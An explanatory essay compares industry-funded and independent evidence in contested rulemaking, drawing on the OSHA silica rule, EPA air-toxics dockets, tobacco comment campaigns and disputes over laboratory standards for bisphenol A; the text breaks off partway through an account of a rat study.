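# Industry-Funded and Independent Evidence in Contested Rulemaking

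## How evidence enters a rulemaking, and who supplies it

Rulemaking is how a government agency writes binding rules under powers given to it by statute. For example, a legislature may decide that workplaces should be safe and leave an agency to set how much dust a worker may breathe. The agency needs evidence to set that limit, and much of it comes from outside the agency. Some comes from the *regulated parties*, the companies and trade associations whose conduct or costs the rule would change, and some from universities, medical bodies, unions and campaign groups.

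When these parties dispute a rule, they usually dispute the evidence as well, and people have long suspected that whoever pays for a study influences what it finds. Tobacco is the best-documented case, because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal papers. Records also exist for the alcohol, food, chemical, pesticide and pharmaceutical industries. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence developers, who comment on proposed rules and file safety documents with regulators.

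### One rule from start to finish

Silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who breathe it as fine dust can develop lung cancer or silicosis, an irreversible lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the U.S. agency for worker safety, set its first exposure limits in 1971, at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in most industries and at least 250 in construction. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Brief for Respondents* (2017) recounts that a federal research institute recommended a limit of 50 in 1974, and that OSHA asked for public comment on the idea, then dropped it for more than two decades.

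After work resumed in 1997, OSHA met the affected industries in 1999 and 2000, took advice from small businesses in 2003, and had seven outside scientists review its draft risk assessment in 2010. Those contacts are on record, but many in other rulemakings are not. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters 2011) explains that an agency generally has to log its dealings with outsiders only after it publishes a proposal, so earlier phone calls, meetings and shared drafts may leave no trace in the public file. Courts have unintentionally made this early stage more important. They may require an agency to take comments again if it materially changes a rule after proposing it, so officials try to have the text nearly finished before the public sees it.

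OSHA published its proposal in September 2013, with a limit of 50 micrograms for every industry it covered. This began the stage that American lawyers call *notice and comment*, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The proposal and the submissions go into the *docket*, the public file of that rulemaking. A *submission* is anything a party gives the agency to consider in its decision, such as a letter, testimony, a study, an expert report or a legally required filing. OSHA first allowed three months for written comments, then extended the period to five. Wagner and colleagues note that a party that doesn't file detailed comments by the deadline loses its chance to appeal later.

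Public hearings followed in March and April 2014. They ran for 14 days, with more than 200 witnesses, according to ISHN's trade article *OSHA issues final silica rule*. One witness was Alan White, a 48-year-old foundry worker who had learned at 44 that he had silicosis. By the time of the hearings, he struggled to climb two flights of stairs. Participants then had two months to send in more data and another eleven weeks to submit closing arguments. By the end, OSHA had over 2,000 comments, totaling about 34,000 pages.

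OSHA published the final rule in March 2016, with a long preamble explaining its reasons. It kept the limit of 50 but changed many other provisions in response to comments. It also lowered its estimates of what the rule would prevent each year, from 688 deaths and 1,585 illnesses in the proposal to 642 deaths and 918 illnesses.

Industry groups then brought six challenges to the rule and unions brought two, which the D.C. Circuit decided together in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). Under the *substantial evidence* test, the judges asked whether OSHA had identified the facts behind its decision, stated its assumptions and given reasons for rejecting significant contrary evidence, rather than whose science was better. OSHA also had to show a significant risk at the old limits. The Supreme Court has suggested that a one-in-a-thousand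 chance of death can count as significant and that one in a billion probably does not. OSHA had estimated that 45 years of work at the old general limit would cause 85 extra deaths from non-cancerous lung disease per 1,000 workers, compared with 44 at the new limit.

Industry attacked a study behind those figures because it had smoking histories for only half of the workers. OSHA had already conceded in the rule's preamble that complete smoking data would be ideal, and had explained why it relied on the study anyway. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding and rejected all of industry's other challenges. The court sided with the unions, who thought the rule too weak, on one point and sent it back to OSHA, which had not adequately explained why it left out job protections for workers whose doctors advise them to avoid silica.

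Wagner and colleagues cite work by Cary Coglianese showing that the parties voluntarily dropped nearly half of the court petitions against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1979 and 1990 before any oral hearing. A lawsuit can reopen private talks. On a rule about wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups commented, but only three groups went to court. Two environmental organisations that had won concessions earlier were not among the three, and the litigation weakened those concessions.

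### A hearing with questions, and a written consultation

OSHA's hearings go beyond what ordinary American rulemaking requires. The governing regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of hearing*, calls for an independent presiding officer, a verbatim transcript and an opportunity for cross-examination "on crucial issues". In the silica rulemaking, anyone who gave notice in time could ask to testify or to question witnesses. A trade association's toxicologist or a union's doctor might therefore have to answer questions from the other side's lawyer. Five of the seven scientists who had reviewed OSHA's draft also attended and filed comments afterwards. OSHA can decide on written comments alone unless someone objects to the proposal and requests a hearing.

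A written consultation in the United Kingdom gives no such opening. In late 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care asked for views on tobacco and vaping measures, including a ban on tobacco sales to a whole generation. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments, reports that the form had 71 questions and drew almost 120,000 responses, around 90,000 of them suspected to be from bots. For the industry's responses, the researchers relied on a journalist's freedom-of-information request, which named 13 organisations. A request naming more might have been refused on grounds of cost. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* describes a simpler form on e-cigarettes, with nine yes-or-no questions, each with an optional box for reasons. The Scottish Government published the answers of those who gave permission.

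The two systems are not exact counterparts. The 2023 consultation prepared a bill for Parliament, whereas OSHA was writing a rule under an existing statute. British parliamentary committees also do hear witnesses. The Commons inquiry into e-cigarettes, for instance, took oral testimony as well as written submissions, of which *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons Science and Technology Select* counts 95. The British health department was stricter than OSHA about disclosure, since it required respondents to declare links to the tobacco industry, while OSHA only asked about financial ties.

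### Whose evidence counts as independent

The disclosures OSHA requested when it proposed its silica rule are still useful as a checklist. In its notice, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2013), the agency invited anyone submitting research to say who had funded and sponsored it, whether an affected party had reviewed the findings beforehand, and what financial relationships the investigators had with organisations interested in the rule. It put similar questions to people commenting on its own analysis.

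OSHA had never before asked commenters to disclose their financial backing, and Scientific American reported that a group of senators wrote to object. Business groups feared that the agency would attack commenters' motives and neglect what they had written, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *OSHA Asks Rule Commenters to Disclose Financial Backing* (2013). The worry is fair up to a point, because a study's funding does not make it wrong, though OSHA did promise to consider everything it received. But readers who do not know who funded a study cannot ask whether the funding mattered. *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions* describes a time when regulators held hearings closed to the public, invited industry representatives to testify, and assumed they were scientifically objective.

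*Industry-funded evidence* is evidence that a regulated party paid for, commissioned or wrote, or that comes from someone with a financial tie to one. *Independent evidence* is evidence whose authors and funders have no such tie. Only money from regulated parties matters for this definition, so a study that a union paid for would count as independent in the silica dispute, although the union had a stake in the result.

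Researchers who compare submissions mostly sort them by the organisation that sent them. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation*, a study of e-cigarette regulation in New Zealand, put tobacco and e-cigarette businesses and the groups they fund in one category, and health charities, medical associations, health services and university research groups in the other. This is a sensible way to classify submitters, but it doesn't show where their evidence came from, because a trade association can cite a university's study and a health charity can cite a company's trial.

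### Four kinds of submission

**Required test data** are data that companies must submit to the agency by law. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the United States must first pay for a set of toxicity studies and submit them to the EPA. Many of these are *guideline studies*, which follow an official protocol and laboratory practice standard. The protocol limits how the company may test, though the company still chooses the laboratory. The silica rule had no such set of studies because the dust is a by-product of work, not a product that companies seek approval to sell.

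Commissioned studies and expert reports are produced because of the dispute. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how cigarette companies paid consultants to prepare expert testimony for Congressional hearings and to review the scientific literature. Law firms acting for the companies also funded research, including projects on the health effects of stress and low-protein diets, which drew attention away from smoking. Agencies commission work too. For the silica proposal, OSHA had Inforum, a non-profit corporation based at the University of Maryland, model the effect on jobs. OSHA concluded from the results that the effect would be negligible and slightly positive.

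**Existing literature** is research that a party finds and cites. Industry groups cited studies that they said showed silica does no harm below a certain level of exposure, and that this level was higher than OSHA's new limit. OSHA replied that the studies had used poorly soluble, non-reactive particles, and that silica is not such a particle. The dispute was about whether the studies were relevant, not who had funded them.

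**Opinion** is a judgement about what the agency ought to do. ISHN's *Thousands comment on OSHA's silica proposal* reports a complaint by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that commented on the rule. The group complained that OSHA had made the proposal weaker for workers and cheaper for companies by raising the exposure level at which employers must pay for medical examinations. Anyone could check in the text that OSHA had raised the level, but whether the change was bad depends on how much protection is worth the expense.

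Alan White's testimony fits none of these categories well. It was first-hand evidence, but about one man. Submissions also mix categories. A single letter from a trade association can contain a commissioned cost estimate, a page of citations and a good deal of opinion.

### Why the agency needs the companies

Agencies need industry evidence even when they distrust it. OSHA may set a health standard only if employers can meet it technically and afford it. For silica, it had to judge whether foundries, brick makers and builders could get the dust down in most operations most of the time, and compare the cost with each industry's revenues and profits. The people who run the foundries know most about this. Wagner and colleagues say that industry also held much of the information on industrial processes that the EPA needed for its rules on toxic air pollution. OSHA identified hydraulic fracturing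 as an industry the silica rule would affect only after it had finished its preliminary economic analysis. A federal study done with industry partners had found workers in that industry breathing too much silica.

Companies have good reason to care what the docket contains. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* puts the silica rule's projected cost to employers at just over $1 billion a year. Favourable evidence may persuade the agency to require less. Even if it does not, the agency must answer it, which takes staff and time, and a poor answer gives the company's lawyers grounds for appeal. Delay alone saves companies money when compliance is expensive. Legal scholars call it *information capture* when a party gains control over a rule through the volume and technical complexity of its submissions.

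Industry criticism can also be right. Bero writes that the EPA revised its early-1990s assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke in response to valid objections, which improved the report, though the volume of tobacco industry comments probably delayed its release. Submitting a lot of evidence does not guarantee a win in court, because judges who refuse to choose between scientific camps will usually uphold the agency's choice if the agency has explained it. A party therefore does best to persuade the agency before the final rule comes out.

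Advocates of regulation also select evidence. Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry, says that public health groups are likely to present risks in a way that emphasises harm, just as industry groups are likely to play it down. She expects most of the known examples to involve industry, partly because sponsoring and attacking research is expensive and companies have more to spend. Her other reason is that the industry cases came to light through lawsuits that forced companies to open their files. Health charities have rarely had to open theirs, so the shortage of known cases on the advocates' side is weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks.

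The two sides' evidence can differ in amount, quality and bias, and each needs a separate comparison. The side that submits the most pages may submit the worst studies, and a carefully run study can still be biased because its research question suited its sponsor.

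## How much each side submits, and whether volume moves the rule

The fullest count of what each side sends an agency comes from Wagner and colleagues, who studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution from large plants, nearly all that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. They followed each rule from its first recorded contacts to the revisions made after it was final. Each rule covers one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. By law, the limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%, so the EPA has to know a good deal about how those plants work before it can write a rule.

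### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Law students used the index of each docket to count the letters, calls and meetings and code each one by type, date and sender. They then read the preamble to each final rule, where the EPA lists the significant comments and its answers, and recorded whether the agency had agreed or refused to weaken or strengthen the rule.

Before publishing a proposed rule, the EPA averaged 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups, mostly environmental campaigners. It also averaged 86 written exchanges per rule with companies it had formally asked for information, so about half of industry's early contact consisted of answering the agency's questions. The EPA did not have to log any of these contacts, so the true totals are probably higher. Conversations with former staff suggested that who made a contact did not affect whether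 the agency logged it.

After the proposal was published, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%, or about 35 comments per rule compared with 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. This imbalance is large even for American rulemaking. In an earlier study of 40 rules from four agencies, which Wagner and colleagues cite for comparison, Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that business sent 57% of comments, public interest groups 6% and other non-governmental organisations 22%.

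Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 66 of the 90 rules because it had missed a deadline set by Congress, and Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those orders. A deadline suit is cheap and nearly always succeeds, because the court only has to decide whether there was a deadline and whether the agency missed it. After forcing the EPA to start work on a rule, the groups mostly left its content to others. The researchers suspect that this backfired, because an agency hurrying to meet a court's deadline depends even more on the companies that have the data.

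The final rules moved in industry's direction. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

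These figures on influence are much less reliable than the figures on participation. The EPA's preambles generally do not name the commenters, so the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening change from public interest groups. Their coders often disagreed, with agreement on changes favouring the public interest side as low as 0.36, compared with the 0.75 the researchers used as a yardstick. The researchers also could not tell large changes from small ones. Agencies also have a legal reason to prefer deletions, because a deletion is less likely than an addition to require another round of comments.

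The correlation is hard to interpret because changes in industry's favour also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, who presumably were not asking for them. Wagner and colleagues explain this by saying that both sides comment more on the same rules. That is plausible, but the link with industry's comments could have a similar explanation, since a long and complicated rule may attract more comments and also need more corrections. The EPA may also have proposed some rules in a stricter form than it wanted because it expected pushback.

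Lobbying continued after the final rule. The EPA later revised about 70% of the rules, five times each on average, and mostly without taking comments. Petitions or lawsuits followed 20 of the 90 rules. Industry alone filed against nine of them, public interest groups alone against four, and both against seven.

### How too much information could capture a rule

A year before the air-toxics study, its lead author described how such an imbalance could arise without anyone bribing or befriending an official. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) argues that American law rewards people for overwhelming an agency with detail.

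Her argument starts from the agency's duty to consider comments under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs most federal rulemaking. Courts have read this as a duty to answer every significant comment. In 1977 an appeals court threw out a rule on processing whitefish partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not answered an important technical comment. In a later case, the court held that the EPA should have addressed some comments it had passed over as too vague. The D.C. Circuit has limited the duty, saying that an agency need respond only to comments that challenge "a fundamental premise". But an official who receives a thousand-page submission has to read it to find out which comments those are.

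Congress asked agencies for a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose. But courts have struck down several rules because the agency left something out, and Wagner knew of no case in which a court had rejected a rule because the explanation was too long or too technical to follow. It is therefore safest for an agency to answer everything. Even for a minor rule, Wagner writes, the EPA typically prepares a report of more than a hundred pages responding to comments.

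The parties that file all this material don't pay for the staff time needed to read it. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to decide what matters, but nobody limits what goes into a rulemaking docket. Since a party that leaves a point out may lose the chance to raise it in court, a company with engineers and lawyers on its payroll has a strong incentive to include everything.

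Groups with little money suffer most. An environmental group must read the same docket before it can comment usefully, then justify the expense to donors who have probably never heard of the rule. Major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of the air-toxics standards. If the group gives up, the agency hears objections and litigation threats only from industry, and nobody is left to point out which of industry's arguments are padding. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

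The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on the courts. Wagner concedes that most judges reviewing the EPA's technical rules defer to the agency, and that the strict decisions are exceptions. In a later study of the same 90 rules, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, she found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them. She also reports that public interest groups won virtually all of the cases they brought, but that the EPA then mostly ignored the rulings or read them narrowly, and did not issue corrected rules.

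Wagner argues that even an agency that can easily recover from a defeat in court has reason to fear a lawsuit, because litigation is slow and expensive whoever wins. Anyone who can credibly threaten to sue therefore has leverage. That may be right, though few commenters seem to make the threat openly. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports in its literature review that Libgober and Rashin read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most of them simply supplied information.

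Industry also does not always bring the technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in 40 federal dockets on AI, after adjusting for comment length. A company can fill a docket with engineering detail and cite nothing, but the finding does suggest that information capture is a risk in some rulemakings and not a general description of them. Wagner herself expects it mainly where a rule is technical, obscure and hard to explain to the public.

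### A quarter of a million comments on menthol

The menthol cigarette dispute was well known and easy to explain, and the volume of comments came from mass campaigns, which send thousands of copies of the same short letter. An agency can answer all the copies at once, but detailed technical comments take up its experts' time because each may raise a different point.

In 2022 the FDA proposed to ban menthol in cigarettes and flavours in cigars, and received 246,808 comments. Villanti, Tomaino and colleagues (2026), in *Public Comments and Federal Rulemaking for Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars*, used software to look for repeated wording and classed 97% of the menthol comments and 93% of the cigar comments as form letters. About 2% of the total, 4,774 comments, were unique.

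Rutgers researchers tied 44% of all the menthol comments, and 10% of the cigar comments, to particular tobacco companies. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes how the companies solicited them. Companies emailed their customers during the comment period and urged them to act. The emails linked to company websites that assembled a personalised letter from a menu of ready-made arguments and submitted it to the FDA. Reynolds American called its campaign "Own It, Voice It", and Altria's was "Voices for Consumer Choice".

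Across both dockets, about a third of the comments were tied to a company. Villanti and colleagues conclude that most comments were form letters reflecting tobacco company talking points. That conclusion goes further than the tracing supports, since a shopkeepers' campaign might use the same arguments without help from a cigarette maker.

Among people who wrote in their own words, 96% opposed the menthol ban and 99% opposed the cigar ban, so the companies did not invent the opposition. These figures describe what the FDA had to read, but they are weak evidence of general opinion because people who write to the agency are not a cross-section of the public. Lost sales and revenue came up in 35% of the unique menthol comments and 49% of the unique cigar comments, and many others warned of an illicit market. Only 3% to 5% discussed the health evidence behind the rules, so almost a quarter of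 a million comments gave the FDA very little help with the science.

The volume of comments may still have mattered. In 2024 the U.S. health secretary said the menthol ban would take more time because so many people had commented, and in January 2025 the government withdrew both rules. Villanti criticizes officials for treating the number of comments as a reason for delay without asking how many were unique or how much the companies had shaped them.

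But the comments probably did not cause the delay. The FDA should have finished dealing with them by the time it sent its final rules to the White House in 2023. The administration postponed the rules in April 2024, seven months before a presidential election, and opponents had been arguing in the press that a ban would lead to more policing in Black communities. The number of comments gave the administration a respectable reason to wait, but it is hard to say whether it had any other effect.

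### Comments written by machines

The menthol comments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the docket closed. A campaign today could use a language model to word every letter differently. Software that searches for repeated phrases would count those letters as unique, as would the near-duplicate check that Tran and colleagues used to remove mass campaigns from their AI dockets. It is unclear how many such comments agencies received in 2025 and 2026. The suspected bot responses to the British tobacco consultation are poor evidence of AI writing, because a bot can submit a fixed text as easily as a generated one.

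Language models may matter more for technical comments than for form letters, which were already cheap to produce. Parties used to need a consultant to write fifty pages of plausible objections to an emissions model, and the expense somewhat limited how much they filed. That limit weakens if a language model can draft the objections in an afternoon, but the agency still has to work out which points deserve an answer. The same tools could also help a small environmental group read a docket it could not otherwise afford to read. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

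### Whether comments change the text

According to Tran and colleagues, early studies such as Golden's in 1998 found little evidence that taking part in rulemaking gave business disproportionate influence. Yackee and Yackee came to the opposite conclusion in 2006, finding that business comments influenced the content of final rules and that comments from others did not. Most of the rules they studied attracted little public attention, with about 42 comments each on average, few enough for officials to read in full.

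Mass campaigns look far less effective. Balla and colleagues (2022) found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. This is compatible with the later work by Yackee and others showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, provided that the number counts separate submissions making separate points. The 115 former EPA regulators surveyed by Topazian and colleagues (2024) said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Former officials are unlikely to admit that they gave way to a large number of form letters, but their answers fit the other findings. If they are right, the 35 or so industry comments on a typical air-toxics rule could have had more effect on its wording than 170,000 form letters about menthol had on the rule they addressed.

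Much of this research has to infer influence from what agencies write about comments, but an agency can discuss a comment at length without acting on it. Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and checked whether the binding text had changed. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation, as Tran and colleagues report it, is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping the policy they wanted.

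The number of times a preamble mentions a company is thus a poor guide to the company's influence. Love's finding also somewhat weakens the information capture argument. Agencies must spend time answering comments, but a company may get nothing more than an answer.

A long rule contains hundreds of separate obligations, such as thresholds, deadlines and reporting duties, and an agency can revise one without changing the others. Fan and Yao used language models, whose work they checked against blind human readings, to extract 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rules and match them to the comments that addressed them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

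This difference suggests that comments influence the EPA, but it shrinks when the comparison is between obligations in the same rule. Within a rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily commented obligations, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may be no effect. Perhaps the EPA rewrites more of a contentious rule, including the parts that nobody mentioned. Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comment. Which side commenters took also made little difference, which suggests that the EPA was not counting votes. It revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported.

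Fan and Yao found that organisations outnumbered individuals among commenters on 87% of the heavily commented obligations that the EPA only reworded, and on 57% of those that it changed in substance. This evidence is too weak to show that organisations get better wording and individuals get better rules, because the researchers guessed who was an organisation from the title of each submission and had not checked those guesses. Their method also counted anything filed "on behalf of" someone as coming from an individual, which could misclassify a trade association's lawyer. They conclude more cautiously that the inequality lies mostly in who has the means to find and contest the obligations that matter.

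Some commenters appear to get their own words into the law. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed rules, used a language model to compare 1,000 comments with the provisions they concerned. The model classified the final rule as taking specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of cases, and as meeting the commenter's concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. For provisions that the agency had newly added, the figures were 26.0% and 32.0%. All 1,000 cases involved provisions that had changed, so the rates across whole rules must be lower. The model's classifications also don't prove that a phrase came from a particular comment.

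All of these studies measure what happens between the proposal and the final rule, but industry may have its influence earlier. Wagner and colleagues quote an interview with a corporate official who had spent about nine months turning the company's operating practices into a draft regulation. The draft ran to 300 pages, including a preamble, and the company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". If so, a comparison of the proposed and final texts would not show that impact, because anything the EPA borrowed would already have been in the proposal.

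## What counts as good evidence in a regulatory record

An agency that receives thousands of comments has to decide which ones deserve its experts' time. Researchers who compare the two sides' submissions have a similar problem, because one docket may contain a rat study, a consultant's forecast and a newspaper column. Agencies and researchers both need criteria for grading evidence, and each of the usual criteria has gaps.

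| Criterion | What the grader checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the document deals with the product, exposure or measure in the rule | A document can be on topic and wrong |
| Research or opinion | Whether the author collected or reviewed data, or only gave a view | Some research is poor, and some opinions come from people with long experience |
| Peer review | Whether outside specialists read the work before publication | Reviewers rarely see the laboratory records |
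| Impact factor | How often, on average, other papers cite a journal's recent articles | The quality of the particular article |
| Date | How recent the work is | An old study may still be the best one |
| Independence | Whether the authors or funders have a financial tie to a regulated party | Undisclosed ties, and biases that have nothing to do with money |
| Risk of bias | Whether the design could push the result one way, for example because staff knew which animals had received the chemical | Too few animals, or a badly chosen question |
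| Raw data | Whether other people can check the original measurements | Whether the experiment was worth doing |

Peer review, impact factor and date are quick to check because they do not require understanding the study. In *Assessing the Evidence Submitted in the Development of a Workplace Smoking Regulation*, Montini, Mangurian and Bero (2002) compared 544 publications from a dispute in Maryland and recommended that regulators use all three to decide what to read first. The supporters' journal articles were statistically significantly newer than the opponents', but the median dates were only a year apart, which is little reason to prefer them.

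Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't guarantee that evidence is reliable. In 1996 *Science* published a paper reporting that certain hormone-disrupting chemicals were far more potent in combination. The researchers retracted it the following year, and investigators later concluded that it was fraudulent. McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich write in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* (2012) that the concern raised by the *Science* paper had figured significantly in regulatory decisions.

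Raw data can reveal mistakes that peer reviewers miss. In a study of the weedkiller atrazine, male rats on a high dose developed mammary tumours. According to McCarty and colleagues, an EPA advisory panel reanalysed the data, found that these rats had lived significantly longer than the untreated ones, and attributed the tumours to old age.

### How a content analysis works

*Content analysis* means sorting documents into fixed categories to count and compare them. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *It will harm business and increase illicit trade*, applied it to evidence that four tobacco companies cited against plain cigarette packaging in a 2012 British consultation. They listed all 83 sources the companies had used to argue that plain packs would damage the economy or encourage smuggling, and obtained 74 of them.

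They then wrote a *coding frame*, which turns each criterion into a question with a fixed list of answers. A document could be research, facts and figures, a strategy document or opinion. It could come from an academic outlet, a government, a parliament, a private organisation or the press. A document counted as highly relevant if it dealt with packaging and also with smuggling or economics.

Assessing independence took more work. The researchers looked for a funding statement in the company's submission and in the document itself, and if they found none, they searched elsewhere for an industry connection. They also had to decide what counted as a connection, and they classed an open letter from 51 members of parliament as industry-connected because seven signatories had accepted hospitality from a tobacco company. Another team might reasonably have used a different threshold.

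Two researchers coded the documents, agreed 94% of the time and resolved the rest. Using two coders tests whether the categories are clear enough for different people to apply the same way. But percentage agreement can overstate the coders' reliability when most documents belong in one category. If each coder labelled a random 90% of documents as opinion, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

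The statistic *kappa* corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, 94% agreement, with 82% expected by chance, would give a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Tran and colleagues had four people mark citations in comments on AI and reported a kappa of 0.71 for finding the citations and 1.00 for labelling them.

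Coders can also agree and be wrong. McCarty and colleagues mention a test of one grading tool in which all the outside reviewers thought a study had measured the temperature, when the researchers had only reported the setting on the chamber.

### Guideline studies against academic studies

Agencies have to judge whether an experiment could have detected the harm in question, which content analysts rarely do. A dispute over the chemical bisphenol A shows how hard that judgment can be.

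*Good Laboratory Practice* (GLP), the standard that laboratories follow in guideline studies, began as a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American investigators uncovered misconduct at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and in 1983 a court convicted three men from the laboratory of doctoring data. GLP requires written procedures, trained staff, inspections and the retention of all raw data, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. A separate document, the test guideline, sets out the study's design, including group sizes and *endpoints*, the outcomes that the laboratory must measure.

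Academic scientists usually work without either. They can try new endpoints and varied designs, and their work is checked by grant panels, journal reviewers and other laboratories that try to repeat their results.

Bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics and food-can linings, weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. By 2008, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and, in a draft decision, the FDA had judged it safe at the levels people normally consume. Both agencies relied mainly on a few industry-funded guideline studies and gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies that had reported harm to animals at low doses.

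In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected that GLP covers record-keeping but does not ensure that a study is well designed. They mainly criticised a mouse study led by Rochelle Tyl and funded by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. Tyl had included a *positive control*, a group of mice given natural oestrogen to show that the experiment could detect a hormonal effect. Myers and colleagues pointed out that the dose was very high.

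By the measures the study's critics cited, bisphenol A is about 1,000 times weaker than oestrogen. They therefore calculated that the study would miss any effect of doses below 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which is far more than people consume. They also thought the untreated males' prostates were suspiciously heavy, at over 70 milligrams compared with about 40 elsewhere. The technicians may have weighed some of the surrounding tissue as well.

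In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, Tyl (2009) replied that she had chosen the oestrogen dose because it produced the fullest range of effects, and that some effects had appeared at a tenth of that dose. She said that prostates grow as mice get older. She had used 28 mice of each sex per group, whereas a well-known academic finding of enlarged prostates rested on six or seven males per group. Two other teams had failed to repeat that finding. Many academic researchers had injected bisphenol A or implanted it under the skin. When people swallow it, the gut and liver convert more than 95% into an inactive form before it reaches the general circulation.

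Vom Saal and Myers (2010) then noted in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* that Tyl had given the age of her mice as about 14 weeks in the original paper, 18 weeks in her reply and 24 weeks in testimony to an FDA panel. The inconsistency was awkward for someone defending GLP, which is supposed to guarantee accurate records, but it does not prove that the laboratory's own records were wrong.

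Five trade associations, including the one that had funded Tyl, also replied. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, agreed that agencies should not reject a study solely because it did not follow GLP, but thought GLP studies deserved more weight. Their best argument was that an agency can inspect all the records of a GLP study, while a journal's reviewers usually see only a summary. Tweedale (2010), writing under the same title, countered that companies rarely publish their GLP studies in high-quality journals, but also asked academics to make their methods and data more freely available.

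Many of these points are compatible, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of an insensitive test and a sensitive test on seven mice can produce a fluke. In 2023, EFSA cut the amount of bisphenol A it considers safe to consume each day by a factor of about 20,000, citing effects on the immune system. The change shows how much can depend on which endpoints an agency considers, though it does not confirm the prostate findings.

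### A flawless study of the wrong endpoint

Even if Tyl's critics were wrong about the doses and the prostates, and her study had no flaws, it would have provided little evidence about the brain. Tyl had not tested for effects on brain structure, brain chemistry or behaviour, which made up the largest part of the academic literature on low doses.

She explained that studies of this type are not designed to do so, and that separate guidelines cover damage to the nervous system. A study funded by the Japanese health ministry had included standard behavioural tests and found no effect. This defence is reasonable, but an agency still could not use her results to rule out harm to the brain.

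Klimisch and co-workers proposed the most widely used grading system in 1997. According to *Evaluating reliability and risk of bias of in vivo animal data*, it became the established method in European chemicals regulation. It sorts studies into four categories: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable. The top category is mainly for studies that follow an accepted test guideline, preferably under good laboratory practice (GLP). A flawless guideline study would therefore get the top score even if it didn't measure the outcome that worried the agency.

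*A proposed framework for the systematic review and integrated assessment (SYRINA)* lists other faults in the Klimisch method. The method gives graders very little guidance and focuses on how well researchers report their work. It also rates GLP studies as more reliable by default, although there is no evidence that they have a lower risk of bias.

Newer methods include the one in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, which covers relevance as well as reliability. But a comparison of four methods found that the choice of method can change a study's grade. Klimisch scores are still in use, and software written for *The TOXIN knowledge graph*, a tool for assessing cosmetics, assigns them automatically.

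### A published study that was too small

In September 2012, Gilles-Eric Séralini and colleagues published *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide*, a two-year rat study of NK603, a maize that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive the weedkiller Roundup. They reported that females in every treated group died two to three times as often as untreated females. The paper had passed peer review, and the research did not come from Monsanto. *Republished study*, the version they later published elsewhere, states that they also assigned the rats to groups at random and used a GLP-accredited laboratory.

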